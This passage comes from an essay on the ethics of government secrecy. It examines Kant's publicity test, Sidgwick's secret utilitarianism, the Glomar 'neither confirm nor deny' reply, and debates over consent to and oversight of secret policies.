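Luban suggested closing the gap by adding a condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses. If publicity would defeat a maxim, that is a sign of injustice only if whatever defeats it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. An official would then have to ask who would frustrate the plan and whether they would be right to do so.

This deals with most of the awkward cases. The mafiosi have no right to hide from a lawful arrest, so the fact that they would defeat the raid by hiding does not count against the police. The regime would defeat the family's plan by murdering the refugees, so that failure does not count against the family. Small states that unite against a greedy neighbour are defending themselves, so their resistance does count, as does Prime Minister X's decision to hire more bodyguards.

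People can resist a policy without using force. Luban imagines courts that aim at peace rather than justice, but let people believe they aim at justice because people then accept their decisions more readily. If the courts announced this, the policy might collapse. Litigants who then stopped trusting the courts would have good reason, so the failure would count against the courts. A doctrine's failure would not count against it in the same way if people rejected it only because it was complicated or asked a lot of them.

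A secret devaluation is harder to judge. The people who sold the currency on hearing the finance minister's plan would include pensioners protecting their savings, who would be doing nothing wrong. Their resistance seems justified, yet it is far from clear that the devaluation is unjust, since it may be the least bad way out of a crisis. Luban can accommodate this, because he takes failing the test as a sign of injustice only when the resistance is justified, and even then not as proof. The minister would still have to weigh the pensioners' losses against the benefit to everyone else, because the test doesn't compare them.

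Luban's repair also makes the test less useful. To decide whether people would be right to resist a policy, an official usually has to know whether the policy wrongs them, which is what she hoped to learn from the test. Anyone who already knows that the small state has a right to its territory can see that annexing it is wrong without imagining an announcement. Kant promised a test that people could apply easily without settling such questions first, and Luban's version does not provide one.

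The test is probably still useful as a method of inquiry. An official who runs it must list the people who would try to stop her and state their best reasons, and some of those people may not have occurred to her. She may also find it easier to judge a particular objection, such as a pensioner's complaint about savings, than the justice of a whole policy. But the method relies on her listing the objectors honestly. Luban suggested that the best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the policies will be made public.

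### Sidgwick's secret morality

Kant assumed that if a policy has to be secret to succeed, the need for secrecy counts against it. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, argued that secrecy can make an act right. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Announcing a principle is itself an act, so a utilitarian judges it by its consequences, which are sometimes bad.

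His argument begins with acts that are harmless only while they are rare. A single traveller can safely cross a bridge that would break under an army. If everyone chose celibacy, humanity would die out, but nobody blames a celibate person, because there is no danger that too many people will do the same. People can even say openly that celibacy is permissible, since saying so does not weaken others' wish to marry.

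Lying is different because most people stay honest out of a belief that lying is wrong, and that belief would fade if everyone openly agreed that people may lie when they like. A particular lie may do more good than harm only as long as people don't learn that such lies are permissible. Sidgwick concluded that it can be right to do something "with comparative secrecy" that would be wrong in the open. Since this conclusion could also do harm if it spread, he thought that utilitarians should keep it fairly secret too, although he published it in a book that reached a seventh edition. Luban calls this position "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

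Sidgwick also discusses rebellion, but his conclusion contrasts with Kant's demand for a principle that the rebel and the public could both state aloud. He observes that most people think rebellion is sometimes morally necessary. They also think governments should always resist it and severely punish the leaders if it fails, since otherwise people would rebel without good reason. Such punishment needs the support of a public that believes the rebels did wrong and did not merely misjudge their chances. The best outcome may therefore be for the rebel to do the right thing and for everyone else to condemn him.

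Sidgwick's and Kant's views differ on whether a government may secretly pay a ransom. Suppose a government says it never pays kidnappers, because payment encourages kidnapping, but secretly pays to save one hostage. On Sidgwick's reasoning, the payment may be right if it stays secret and wrong if it becomes known. On Kant's test, it is unjust because the government could not announce that it sometimes pays while claiming that it never does. Luban's repair leads to a mixed result, because citizens who learn of the payment are justified in no longer believing their government, but kidnappers who learn of it are not justified in taking more hostages. The secret may also get out, since the kidnappers know who paid them and may tell others.

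Sidgwick was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He called his conclusions paradoxical and thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that breaking a useful rule would do no harm on the whole. He also warned that concealment damages a person's habit of telling the truth, and he found good utilitarian reasons for the public to keep believing that secrecy cannot make a bad act good.

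### Replies to Sidgwick

Sidgwick thought the need for concealment would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians, because everyone would accept the same exceptions to the same rules. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, argues that the need would remain. If people did not know that their neighbours were also utilitarians, they would have the same reasons for concealment as before. If they did know, cooperation would suffer because they could no longer rely on promises, which each person would keep only when the utilitarian calculation favoured doing so.

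Piper also argues that a utilitarian in ordinary society has to hide his beliefs as well as his acts, because neighbours who knew his principles could work out when he would secretly break a rule. This leaves him no obvious way to persuade anyone else to share his beliefs.

Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends a publicity requirement against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who side with Sidgwick but support openness in most circumstances. Hooker holds that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, guiding behaviour and justifying one's conduct to others. Someone who acts on a rule that must stay secret cannot use it to justify herself to the people she has affected.

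Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, thinks that no version of the publicity condition succeeds. Some philosophers have said that a secret morality is a contradiction in terms, but a utilitarian could give up the word "morality" and keep the view. Eggleston also argues that the condition begs the question. A utilitarian judges teaching or hiding a theory by its consequences, like any other act, and forbidding that judgment assumes that utilitarianism is false.

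Eggleston adds that the requirement would rule out almost every moral theory, including Kant's. Suppose a woman can avoid telling a lie only by doing something that makes everyone stop believing in Kant's ethics. Kant's ethics forbids the lie, so it requires her to make everyone stop believing in it. The example is far-fetched, but Eggleston's argument requires only that such a case be possible.

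His argument is about which moral theories could be correct, and it does not transfer easily to governments. Unlike a theory, a minister claims authority over citizens, so someone could accept that the correct moral theory might have to stay hidden and still deny that a minister may rule people for reasons she conceals.

In *Government House Moral Theory*, Brian Kogelmann (2021) asks whether officials may hide their real reasons. He looks for a case against it in the work of Bernard Williams, a fierce critic of secret utilitarianism, but finds none of Williams's arguments good enough and concludes that a blanket ban on false rationales lacks a compelling justification. Such a ban may go too far, since an undercover detective has to give false reasons for much of what she does. But the objections to secrecy from consent and accountability do not depend on Williams's arguments.

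Sidgwick's doctrine is also riskier when an official follows it than when a private person does. The official has to judge that the policy does good, that it will stay secret, and that the damage would be tolerable if it came out. She is judging her own conduct, usually with few people in a position to correct her. Outsiders could not tell an honest follower of Sidgwick from an official hiding a crime, since both would conceal the act and neither would admit to a principle that allowed it. Nor could outsiders count how often officials had made such exceptions.

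## Choosing how specifically to describe the secret policy

Anyone applying Kant's test or measuring how deep a secret is must first decide how specifically to describe the policy. The police raid failed Kant's test only when the maxim included the date. Measuring depth has the same weakness, which Pozen calls the "problem of specification".

Hardly any secret is deep if it is described broadly enough. An employee who knows that her boss will assess her cannot be completely surprised that he held a closed meeting to do it. If everyone knows that the president is trying to defeat terrorists, nobody can be completely surprised by any method he uses, yet people do find some methods more surprising than others. Narrow descriptions have the opposite fault of making almost every secret deep, since almost no outsider knows, for example, which address the police will raid on Tuesday.

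### One program, three descriptions

Skerker (2018), in *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority*, discusses the American interception of al-Qaeda's satellite phone calls. In 1998 the press revealed that US agencies could monitor these calls and use the phones' signals to find targets. Al-Qaeda allegedly then stopped using the phones, though journalists have disputed whether the reports were the reason. Suppose a legislator on an oversight committee had judged the program shortly before the story came out. Her answers would have depended on which description she used:

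| Description | Did the public know there was a secret? | Could officials have announced it? |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies spy on terrorist groups | Yes | Yes, because the groups assumed it already |
| They intercept al-Qaeda's satellite phone calls | Mostly not | Probably not, because al-Qaeda could stop making the calls |
| They are listening to this phone this week | No | No, because its owner would get rid of it |

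Every row describes the same program, but it is a shallow secret that passes Kant's test under the first description and a deep secret that fails it under the last.

The two tests can also give different results for the same description, because people who could defeat a plan may expect things that citizens don't. Skerker thinks a government could safely reveal that it is trying to break into the computers of a particular foreign agency, because every technologically advanced state expects this and defends itself. The government's own citizens might never have imagined the operation, in which case it would be a deep secret that officials could still safely announce.

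A description of a secret policy can be too broad to announce as well as too specific. As Skerker reports, Luban distinguishes three levels of secrets. The police cannot reveal that John Smith is an undercover officer without ending his usefulness, but they can reveal that they use undercover officers. They could not announce a policy of keeping all police activities secret, because the public would object to giving them unchecked power. An official who wants a questionable program to pass therefore needs a description broad enough to leave out the questionable part, but not so broad that it alarms people.

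### What citizens could have expected

Pozen has no general rule for choosing how specifically to describe a policy, and he doubts that anyone could settle the matter in the abstract. He relies instead on notice, asking whether what citizens already knew, including how governments usually behave, could have led them to expect what officials did.

Pozen developed this standard partly through a disagreement with Gutmann and Thompson about the wartime radiation experiments on human subjects. In one of these experiments, in April 1945, doctors at Oak Ridge injected plutonium into a construction worker hospitalized after a car accident, apparently without telling him what it was. Gutmann and Thompson call the experiments a deep secret. Pozen objects that by their own definition the secret looks shallow, at least if the experiments served the war effort, because everyone knew the government was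 keeping military secrets.

Pozen also considers them deep, but only because the technology was so new and its use on people so shocking. We therefore have to ask both whether citizens knew that officials were making secret decisions and whether they could have anticipated decisions of this kind.

Pozen says that the depth of the atomic bomb program depends on whether we describe the secret as weapons development in general or nuclear weapons development in particular. His notice standard favours the narrower description, since hardly anyone outside physics could have expected nuclear weapons. He adds that Americans might have felt differently about declaring war if they had known that it could lead to the use of such devastating weapons. It is hard to say that people's approval of a decision covered a fact that would have changed their minds about it.

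The notice standard has the advantage of not requiring officials to publish operational details, such as which German city they will bomb next. Officials also cannot meet the standard just by pointing to a published rule that permits secrecy. Pozen notes that citizens may believe they have prohibited what the government is doing, in which case the published law makes the secret deeper.

It is less clear whose expectations should count. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that research on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. An American physicist might have done the same. But a few specialists who can guess a secret are a poor substitute for an informed Congress, so their expectations should probably count for little.

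Expectations also depend on how a government has behaved before. After the Senate committee described the CIA's assassination plots in 1975, another plot would have surprised fewer people. By the notice standard, then, a government with a long record of scandals may keep shallower secrets than an honest one doing the same thing for the first time. This is reasonable as a measure of depth, since suspicious citizens are more likely to ask questions, but their suspicion doesn't mean they approve. Officials could also try to create notice easily, by issuing warnings so broad that nothing they did later would count as a surprise. For example, a president's promise to remove a foreign leader "by any means necessary" includes assassination only because it includes every possible method.

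### The Glomar reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a different approach to Kant's test, replacing the original maxim with a higher-order one, a more general principle about when officials may conceal things. One of its examples is the "Glomar" reply, in which an agency refuses to say whether it has the requested records.

The name comes from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific, under the cover story that the billionaire Howard Hughes was mining the seabed. When journalists learned of the operation, the CIA tried to persuade editors not to publish. Harriet Phillippi, a correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, then requested the agency's records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA answered that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that such records existed. *NCND/Glomar*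 (2024), a guide from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), describes this as the first such reply under the Act. The practice is older. *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer* (Langbart, 2024) describes an order of June 1878 in which the Secretary of State told his staff to give outsiders neither "affirmative or negative replies" about the department's work.

A Glomar reply works only if an agency uses it consistently. If the CIA said "we have no records" whenever it had none, and refused to answer only when it had some, every refusal would reveal that records existed. It therefore has to give the same answer in both cases, and according to OGIS, agencies that give a Glomar reply do not ordinarily search for the records.

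The CIA could not have announced a maxim of concealing its attempt to raise this particular submarine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a higher-order version, roughly that an authority with a legitimate ground for withholding a document may refuse to state that ground or admit that the document exists, if doing either would defeat the purpose of withholding it. Officials can publish that principle without giving away any secret. The entry also requires that the public be able to discuss the list of legitimate grounds and that there be procedural checks. It contrasts this with Sidgwick's position, because a government that uses Glomar replies does not deny that it sometimes acts on secret grounds.

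Phillippi's lawsuit is an example of a procedural check. A trial judge ruled for the CIA after reading two secret affidavits, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). It held that the CIA must first explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it could not answer, and that Phillippi must have a chance to challenge the explanation. The judge should consider secret evidence only after that, and only if it was still necessary.

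In May 1977, the government abandoned the Glomar reply in Phillippi's case. According to the court's 1981 opinion in *Phillippi v. C.I.A.*, the CIA admitted to having 154 documents. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld 4. The court let the CIA keep the rest secret. Within a few months of taking office, the Carter administration had decided that it could admit what the previous administration had called a classified fact, though this doesn't prove that the original refusal was unjustified.

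### How higher-order maxims can be abused

Higher-order maxims rightly separate a rule, which people can discuss, from its application, which may have to stay secret. But almost anything can pass if we make the maxim general enough. Luban imagines courts that aim at peace while letting people believe they aim at justice. These courts could not announce what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they could still announce a more general maxim, that officials may let people think they are pursuing one legitimate goal when they are really pursuing another. Announcing this would not defeat the plan, because nobody who heard it would know that it was about the courts.

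According to the entry, how specifically to describe a secret policy is an open problem. Very specific maxims would rule out harmless secrets, such as the location of a weapons store in peacetime. Without a rule for choosing the level of detail, very general maxims may rule out almost nothing. In the Glomar case, the two added conditions seem to protect citizens more than Kant's test does.

Officials can also extend a general principle to new cases. In *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press found that nearly 300 federal agencies and offices issued more than 5,000 Glomar replies in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. The National Security Agency issued just over half of them, and the Department of Veterans Affairs issued 202. The count leaves out the CIA and the FBI, which did not supply figures. Outside the National Security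 Agency, most of the replies cited privacy or law enforcement. Many of these may be proper, since confirming that investigators have a file on someone can damage that person's reputation. Still, the practice became famous because of a Soviet submarine, and agencies now apply it to many records that have nothing to do with national security.

Skerker has the opposite complaint, that the method sometimes fails to excuse secrets it should. He thinks intercepting al-Qaeda's satellite calls could be morally permissible even if the government could not reveal that it had such a program. The government can still announce that it intercepts terrorists' communications, but citizens who heard only this would learn nothing about how it does so.

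### Spotting a convenient description

A judge who suspects that officials chose a description because it passes the publicity test can start with a very specific description and remove details one at a time until the result changes. Whether she should restore the last detail depends on why it changed the result. She can reasonably leave out the date of a raid, because publishing it would mainly have helped criminals escape. But she should restore the fact that doctors injected a patient with plutonium without telling him. Officials could have announced the maxim "Doctors are carrying out medical research for the war" in 1945, but only because it omits what people would have objected to.

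She can also ask what else the description would cover. "Secret military measures" covers both the bombing of a German city and the radiation experiments, so passing the publicity test under that description is no evidence that either was acceptable.

Skerker's way of sorting operations helps determine how specific officials can safely be. He asks whether the adversary is already defending itself, whether it would abandon a useful channel if it knew, and whether disclosure would endanger agents. For example, he thinks an agency can say that it is trying to break the codes protecting another country's nuclear facilities, unless that country still believes the facilities are secret. If officials describe a policy much more vaguely than these risks require, the judge should ask why.

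Another warning sign is a description that changes with the audience. A narrow description helps the government when people challenge Glomar replies. According to OGIS, a requester must usually show that the agency has officially disclosed virtually identical information, and a general acknowledgment of intelligence activities is rarely enough. *Court opinions issued Aug. 6, 2024* (Mulvey, 2024) summarizes a case about the CIA's "operational control" over detainees at Guantanamo Bay. The D.C. Circuit upheld a Glomar reply despite a Senate committee's report on the subject, because the report did not count as the CIA's own acknowledgment. In a petition to the Supreme Court, *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), the requester argues that another appeals court lets judges weigh any relevant evidence that the records exist.

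An agency may tell a court that it has never acknowledged a specific activity while telling legislators that the public has always known about its work in general. These positions can be consistent, because whether the agency has given up its right to secrecy is a different question from whether citizens had meaningful notice. But legislators should not accept this general description as proof of notice when the agency itself says that it reveals nothing about the activity.

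Some details matter both to citizens and to the adversary. If the satellite program had also collected calls made by ordinary Americans, citizens would have needed to know about the method to judge whether it was acceptable, but any description that informed them would also have informed al-Qaeda. The judge would have to record that the program fails at the level of detail citizens need, and then decide whether anything else could justify keeping it secret.

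## Checking whether the public has approved the rules of secrecy

An official can apply Kant's test alone, so a policy can pass it without any citizen's agreement. Thompson's proposal depends on whether citizens have actually approved the rules for keeping secrets. If they have, officials who follow those rules can claim to act with the public's consent. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as approval and on whether outsiders can tell that officials followed the rules.

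### Thompson's principle

Thompson called his proposal "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". As Mokrosinska (2018) describes it in *Why states have no right to privacy*, the proposal lets officials hide the content of a secret policy but requires them to admit that they are keeping secrets in that area, explain why in general terms, and disclose how they adopt and carry out such policies. Citizens who know this much about a government's anti-terrorism intelligence can support or oppose the decision to classify it, and hold officials accountable for that decision.

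Gutmann and Thompson argue that officials must justify a secret in a process that is not itself secret. Suppose a health minister hides the death rates of individual hospitals and says that a committee approved this for good reasons. If the committee and its reasons are also secret, only the people who gave the justification can judge it. A second secret committee to check the first would have the same problem. Parliament could instead openly debate whether ministers may withhold such figures, for how long, and with whose approval, without revealing the figures.

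Pozen also quotes Gutmann and Thompson's complaint that people who defend secrecy by its results neglect how publicity helps make a policy desirable. Public argument can expose mistakes and help people decide which results they want. Patients might prefer to see the death rates even at the risk of some panic, and the minister cannot settle that for them by calculation.

A debate about rules can be remote from what officials do under them, so the principle needs supporting devices. One is public debate about types of policy. Voters can discuss whether the police should use undercover officers, and within what limits, without hearing about any specific operation. This gives citizens a say before officials act, but Thompson admitted that people judging a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it. For example, some British undercover officers formed long relationships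 with women in the protest groups they were spying on, which few supporters of undercover policing can have had in mind.

Partial disclosure makes debate about a policy better informed while the policy is still running. The police might publish the number and cost of their undercover officers, or show the full files to a few outsiders. Similarly, Pozen points out that everyone knows the American intelligence budget exists, many people know roughly what it covers, and members of Congress can look at it. But officials who choose what to release will tend to choose what flatters them, so the rules should specify in advance what they must publish.

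Later review lets citizens find out specifically what the government did in their name, because officials release information once it is no longer sensitive. According to Mokrosinska's companion article, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Polish officials must review classified documents every five years, and Dutch law sets declassification deadlines at 25, 50 and 75 years. The prospect of review may also restrain officials, at least if they expect to be around when it happens.

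### Pozen's three stages

Pozen's version arranges these elements in time:

1. At Time One, citizens set the rules. They decide what officials may hide, for how long and under whose supervision.
2. At Time Two, officials keep secrets under those rules, and citizens accept that they will not know the content.
3. At Time Three, citizens learn what officials did and judge it.

Suppose a parliament passes a law that lets the police pay informers and hide their names. A judge must approve each informer, the police must publish the yearly cost, and the files become public after ten years. The debate and vote take place at Time One. During Time Two, the next ten years, a citizen who asks whether her neighbour is an informer gets no answer, but she knows that the law allows the police to withhold it. At Time Three, she can read the files and see whether the police used informers to catch burglars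 or to spy on a trade union.

Citizens have good reasons to make such a bargain, since secrecy can give them things they want, such as frank advice to ministers or the capture of criminals. Pozen considers the bargain a victory for democracy, not just a concession to necessity, if the public expressly grants the authority, officials use it faithfully, and someone reviews what they did.

The bargain is easiest to defend when the secret is general and officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the public would want them to keep it. It is harder to defend when the secret works against a particular person. A prosecutor who hides evidence that might clear a defendant is like the person keeping the secret in Scheppele's private disputes, and American courts read the Constitution to require prosecutors to disclose such evidence.

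Public rules can also protect the people a secret is about. A tax office has to keep citizens' incomes confidential, but it can publish the rules under which it collects, uses and shares the figures. Pozen argues that people who care about privacy should want this combination. If the rules were secret too, officials could pass the figures around and nobody would know to object.

The model fails if either the first or the last stage is missing. Without Time One, officials have imposed ignorance on citizens. Without Time Three, citizens have handed over a power and will never learn how officials used it.

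### What counts as approval

Citizens must know a rule before they can approve it, but knowing it is not enough. A dictator can print his decrees in every newspaper, and his subjects will know them without having approved them.

Failing to object is slightly better evidence of approval. It counts for most when people know the rule, can object without much risk, and have reason to think objecting might change something. Otherwise, people may be silent only because they are afraid, busy or resigned. Condon (2014), in *Illegal Secrets*, argues that citizens can become apathetic when they know their government is hiding possible wrongdoing and that the courts let it do so. Their silence would then result from the secrecy, so officials could hardly cite it as consent.

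Citizens approve most laws by voting for the people who made them. This form of approval is imprecise, since someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy may dislike its policy on secrecy. If the main parties agree about secrecy, voting will not change the policy. It seems unreasonable to demand a referendum on classification when other policies, such as fishing quotas, are decided without one, but officials who control secrets also control some of the information that voters use to judge them, which is a reason to want more than an ordinary election.

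Debate provides some of what elections lack. It matches the most demanding meaning of publicity that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Luban. In a debate, opponents of a rule can make officials state their reasons, and voters can see which objections went unanswered. But debate alone does not authorize a rule, because a government can hear the objections and then do what it had planned. Most citizens also will not take part.

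A legislator judging a secret program could reasonably look for a public debate and a later vote in which representatives were free to reject or amend the secrecy rule. She should also ask when the rule next comes up for renewal. A 28-year-old who was eight when parliament passed the informers law has had no say in it, although the police still hide names on her behalf.

Anyone checking whether the public has approved the rules of secrecy should also look at the exceptions, because officials can stretch them until they replace the rule that parliament approved. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets ministers veto the release of documents, a power the government was supposed to use only in exceptional cases. Ministers used it to withhold the minutes of the March 2003 Cabinet meetings on military action in Iraq. In an essay for the Blog of the APA, Mokrosinska quotes the Information Commissioner's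 complaint that ministers seemed always to veto the disclosure of Cabinet minutes as an "exceptional case". Parliament had approved the veto, but whether it had approved this use is much less clear.

Emergencies make this worse, because legal limits can slip as the threshold does in Schoenfeld's argument from necessity. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet points out that if the law's list of emergencies omits a crisis, the government can say that the crisis justifies suspending the list. If officials may do the same with rules of secrecy, the rules citizens approved at Time One give them little protection when they most need it.

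### Actual and hypothetical consent

Consent is actual if people gave it, and hypothetical if they would have given it had someone asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would presumably agree. She may not presume agreement from a patient who is awake in the waiting room, because she can ask him.

Second-order publicity uses both actual and hypothetical consent. Officials can ask citizens about the rules for informers, so they need actual consent to those rules. They cannot ask whether to hide a particular informer's name, so they have to judge what citizens would say. The law on informers limits that judgment, and a judge with no stake in the case reviews it.

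Mokrosinska's birthday example shows how actual consent changes a secret. Someone who wants to be surprised asks a friend not to tell her the arrangements for her party. Her request gives him a right to hide his letter about the party and gives her a duty not to read it. In Pozen's surprise party, the guest of honour would probably have agreed to the secret, but nobody had asked her, so her friends were guessing.

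Officials have a motive to treat hypothetical consent as actual consent, because it takes no effort to obtain and nobody can refuse it. If a government could have put a rule to parliament and did not, its belief that parliament would have passed the rule should count for very little. Such a belief should count for more when officials could not have described the operation without ruining it.

Actual consent to a rule also has limits. A parliament that voted to let the police hide informers' names did not agree to everything the informers would do. The vote covers only uses that a reasonable supporter of the law could have expected, which again raises Pozen's question about notice.

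### Mokrosinska on authority

Mokrosinska argues that Thompson's principle repairs something that was never broken. Thompson assumed that citizens' ignorance of a secret policy deprives it of democratic authority, and that publicity about the secrecy makes up for this. Her argument against the assumption has five steps:

1. Political authority is content-independent. People have a duty to obey its directives because of who issued them and how, whatever the directives require.
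2. Democratic authority is of this kind. Someone who thinks that a law is mistaken still has a duty to obey it if it came from a proper democratic process.
3. Citizens therefore authorize the rules under which officials make policies, and need not attend to the content of each policy.
4. If the content does not matter to authorization, neither does knowing the content.
5. Citizens can therefore authorize a policy whose content they do not know, including one whose content the government hides from them.

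She sets two kinds of limits. Policies must respect values such as justice and equality, and officials must follow the procedures that citizens have laid down, including those for classifying information. The argument applies only to shallow secrets.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz objects that state directives are supposed to coordinate what people do, but cannot guide people who have not heard of them. Mokrosinska replies that many secret policies guide only officials. A foreign intelligence program, for example, instructs agents, while ordinary citizens only have to respect its secrecy. This reply does not cover secret rules that citizens themselves have to obey.

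She thinks a state's right to secrecy comes from its relationship with its citizens, who can withdraw that right. The state has no right to privacy against them, so it may not treat its secrets as private matters that they have no legitimate claim to inquire into. In the same way, a stockbroker who loses a client's savings cannot say that what she did with the money was private.

*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the claim that access to government information is a human right. Mokrosinska accepts that this right exists, but argues that a democratic legislature has to define it because people disagree about which information they need to run their own lives. In deciding what people may see, the legislature also decides what officials may withhold. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Serbia after its intelligence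 agency refused to obey the national Information Commissioner's order to release documents. Mokrosinska reads this as the court using Serbia's own information law to determine what the human right required.

Another argument for the right to know starts from citizenship. Citizens employ officials to act for them, so they are entitled to scrutinize what the officials do. But they have also given these officials authority to rule, including authority to make rules about access to information. On this view, the right to know and state secrecy are "co-original", meaning that the same principles establish both.

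In a footnote, she questions whether Thompson himself established his claim that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values that count against it. His reason for openness is accountability, but his reasons for secrecy are that it is sometimes necessary and that it is acceptable where there is second-order publicity, neither of which is the same as accountability. She suspects that he relied implicitly on hypothetical consent, because he remarked that citizens might well agree to such policies if they had the opportunity.

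Mokrosinska's argument is weakest where it moves from saying that people don't need to pay attention to a policy to saying that they don't need to be able to. Hardly anyone reads the tax code, but anyone can, and accountants and journalists read it for the rest of us. Nobody outside the government reads a classified policy. Mokrosinska can reply that a law would have authority even if nobody read it. But on her own account, a policy has authority only while it stays within the limits, and outsiders can't tell whether it does unless someone they trust knows what it says.

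Mokrosinska accepts this as a problem of accountability, which she treats as a necessary condition of democratic authority, and says that citizens must know and authorize the rules under which officials make policy. She and Thompson therefore disagree less than it first appears. They differ about why citizens' ignorance matters, but a legislator who followed either of them would still look for known rules and a working way to hold officials to account. Mokrosinska thinks that second-order publicity only partly provides that accountability.

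### Sagar's doubt about the overseers

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) and an earlier article that outsiders cannot verify that the keepers of secrets follow the rules. Voters and newspapers can punish misconduct only if they hear of it. A legislative committee can see the secret files, but it has to meet behind closed doors, so citizens cannot check the committee any better than they can check the agency. Another body set up to watch the committee would also have to meet in secret.

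An outsider who doubts the committee's honesty therefore learns only a little from a clean report. Suppose she thinks an agency is equally likely to have obeyed the rules or broken them, and that an honest committee would expose nine violations in ten. If the committee reports no violations and she is sure it is honest, her estimate that the agency obeyed the rules should rise from 50 percent to about 91 percent. If she thinks the committee is as likely as not to cover up anything it finds, her estimate should rise only to about 65 percent.

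Mokrosinska replies with ways to make committees more trustworthy. Committees can include members of opposition parties, who gain by exposing the government. In Germany, the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the body that oversees the intelligence services. Kitrosser suggests passing information first to a small group that can vote to send it on to a larger one. Members of the small group would then know that others might see what they had overlooked. She also wants committees to have enough expertise and power to influence a program but stay small enough to limit leaks.

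Sagar points out that opposition members may have partisan aims. A panel of independent experts could do the checking instead, though somebody has to appoint its members. Committees also depend on agencies to hand over files, and Mokrosinska notes that the Dutch parliament's oversight committee has had trouble obtaining them. She suggests giving committees more prestige and the power to compel disclosure.

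These reforms do not refute Sagar, since citizens still have to trust someone they cannot check. But they make a cover-up harder, because more people with different interests would have to join in. In *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, Stirnimann makes the fairly modest proposal that a body should answer for every decision to conceal to at least one other "pair of eyes" from outside it. That would not satisfy a determined sceptic, but it could improve many secret programs.

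### Shallow secrets that hide crimes

Condon objects that citizens may know about a secret and still be unable to stop officials from breaking the law. In 2005, the press revealed that the National Security Agency was intercepting Americans' communications without warrants. In her account, the prospect of reform and accountability appeared only in 2013, when Snowden disclosed how the agency was spying, including its bulk collection of phone records. By then the public had known for more than seven years that the agency was keeping secrets about domestic surveillance.

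The legality of a policy often depends on how officials carry it out. Citizens may know that their government kills suspected terrorists with drones, but they cannot judge whether a strike was lawful without knowing whom it killed and what threat that person posed. Officials can also choose which facts to give the public. In 2013, Judge Colleen McMahon let the Obama administration withhold its legal justification for killing suspected terrorists, including American citizens. In the same decision, she remarked on the administration's "relentless public relations campaign" to persuade people that the killings were legal.

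American courts don't usually ask whether a secret conceals a crime when someone requests documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2012, a federal appeals court let the CIA withhold records of waterboarding on the grounds that waterboarding was an "intelligence method", whether or not it was legal. Condon proposes that courts order disclosure when officials have clearly broken the law, except in the most pressing cases. When illegality is only alleged, the case for disclosure should grow stronger as the allegation becomes more plausible.

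The surveillance example is less damaging to Thompson than it looks. Condon notes that the interception exposed in 2005 and the bulk collection exposed in 2013 were separate programs, and that Congress authorized the first in 2008. The 2005 revelation therefore led to a vote on the rules, though the vote came late and many people disliked the result. The bulk collection was arguably a deep secret until Snowden revealed it. If so, it is evidence about how broadly to describe a secret, not about shallow secrets in general.

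Even so, her main point holds. A public that authorizes officials to keep secrets has not authorized them to commit crimes, but citizens cannot enforce that limit if the secrecy hides the crime. But her proposal would leave judges with hard cases. For example, in December 2013, one federal judge found the bulk collection of phone records probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later another upheld it.

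### Kogelmann on the costs of publicity

The objections so far are that second-order publicity gives citizens too little. Kogelmann warns that publicity can also do harm, an argument from his book *Secret Government* (2021) that Jimmy Alfonso Licon summarizes in a review for the Independent Institute. Voters tend to punish politicians who change their minds, so a senator who debates in public has a reason to defend a position she no longer holds. In private, she can make concessions, test an odd idea and admit that an opponent has found a flaw. Mokrosinska cites studies of the European Council of Ministers and the Swiss parliament with similar findings.

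Most of this argument is about publishing what people say in meetings, and Thompson's principle does not require that. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private. Pozen notes that this knowledge does not seem to spoil their deliberations, and that officials who want to speak frankly need to hide only what they say, not the fact that they are meeting. In 1984, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court openly recognized that the government needs a protected sphere for its deliberations. This is second-order publicity about closed meetings, and Kogelmann's argument gives citizens a reason to approve of keeping the meetings closed.

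His argument is stronger against open debate about the rules of secrecy themselves. A legislator might privately favour shorter classification periods but fear that an opponent will call her weak on terrorism. One remedy is to draft the rules in private and approve them in public, roughly as happened with the American Constitution. The delegates met behind closed doors in 1787, and the states debated the finished text openly before ratifying it. James Madison later said that the delegates would never have adopted a constitution if their debates had been public.

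Publicity can also make officials less truthful about their reasons. Licon cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that people may massage the truth when they know their words will become public. He also cites C. Thi Nguyen's point that experts often rely on trained judgment they cannot explain to outsiders. After twenty years in the job, an intelligence officer may rightly sense that publishing a certain figure would be dangerous. If she has to give a public reason, she may invent one, and citizens would then approve a rule on false grounds.

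This is a drawback of asking officials to explain why they need secrecy. Letting them keep their reasons to themselves would be worse, since outsiders could not tell a sound intuition from a bad motive. An official could instead give the public a general reason and explain the rest to a reviewer with the expertise to question it.

### Later review requires a decision that can still be changed

Time Three can make up for missing consent only if citizens can still correct the decision when they learn of it. The policy or most of its effects must be reversible, and citizens must still have the power to reverse them. Mokrosinska makes part of this point when she says that later disclosure lets citizens investigate wrongdoing but offers "little opportunity to take remedial measures".

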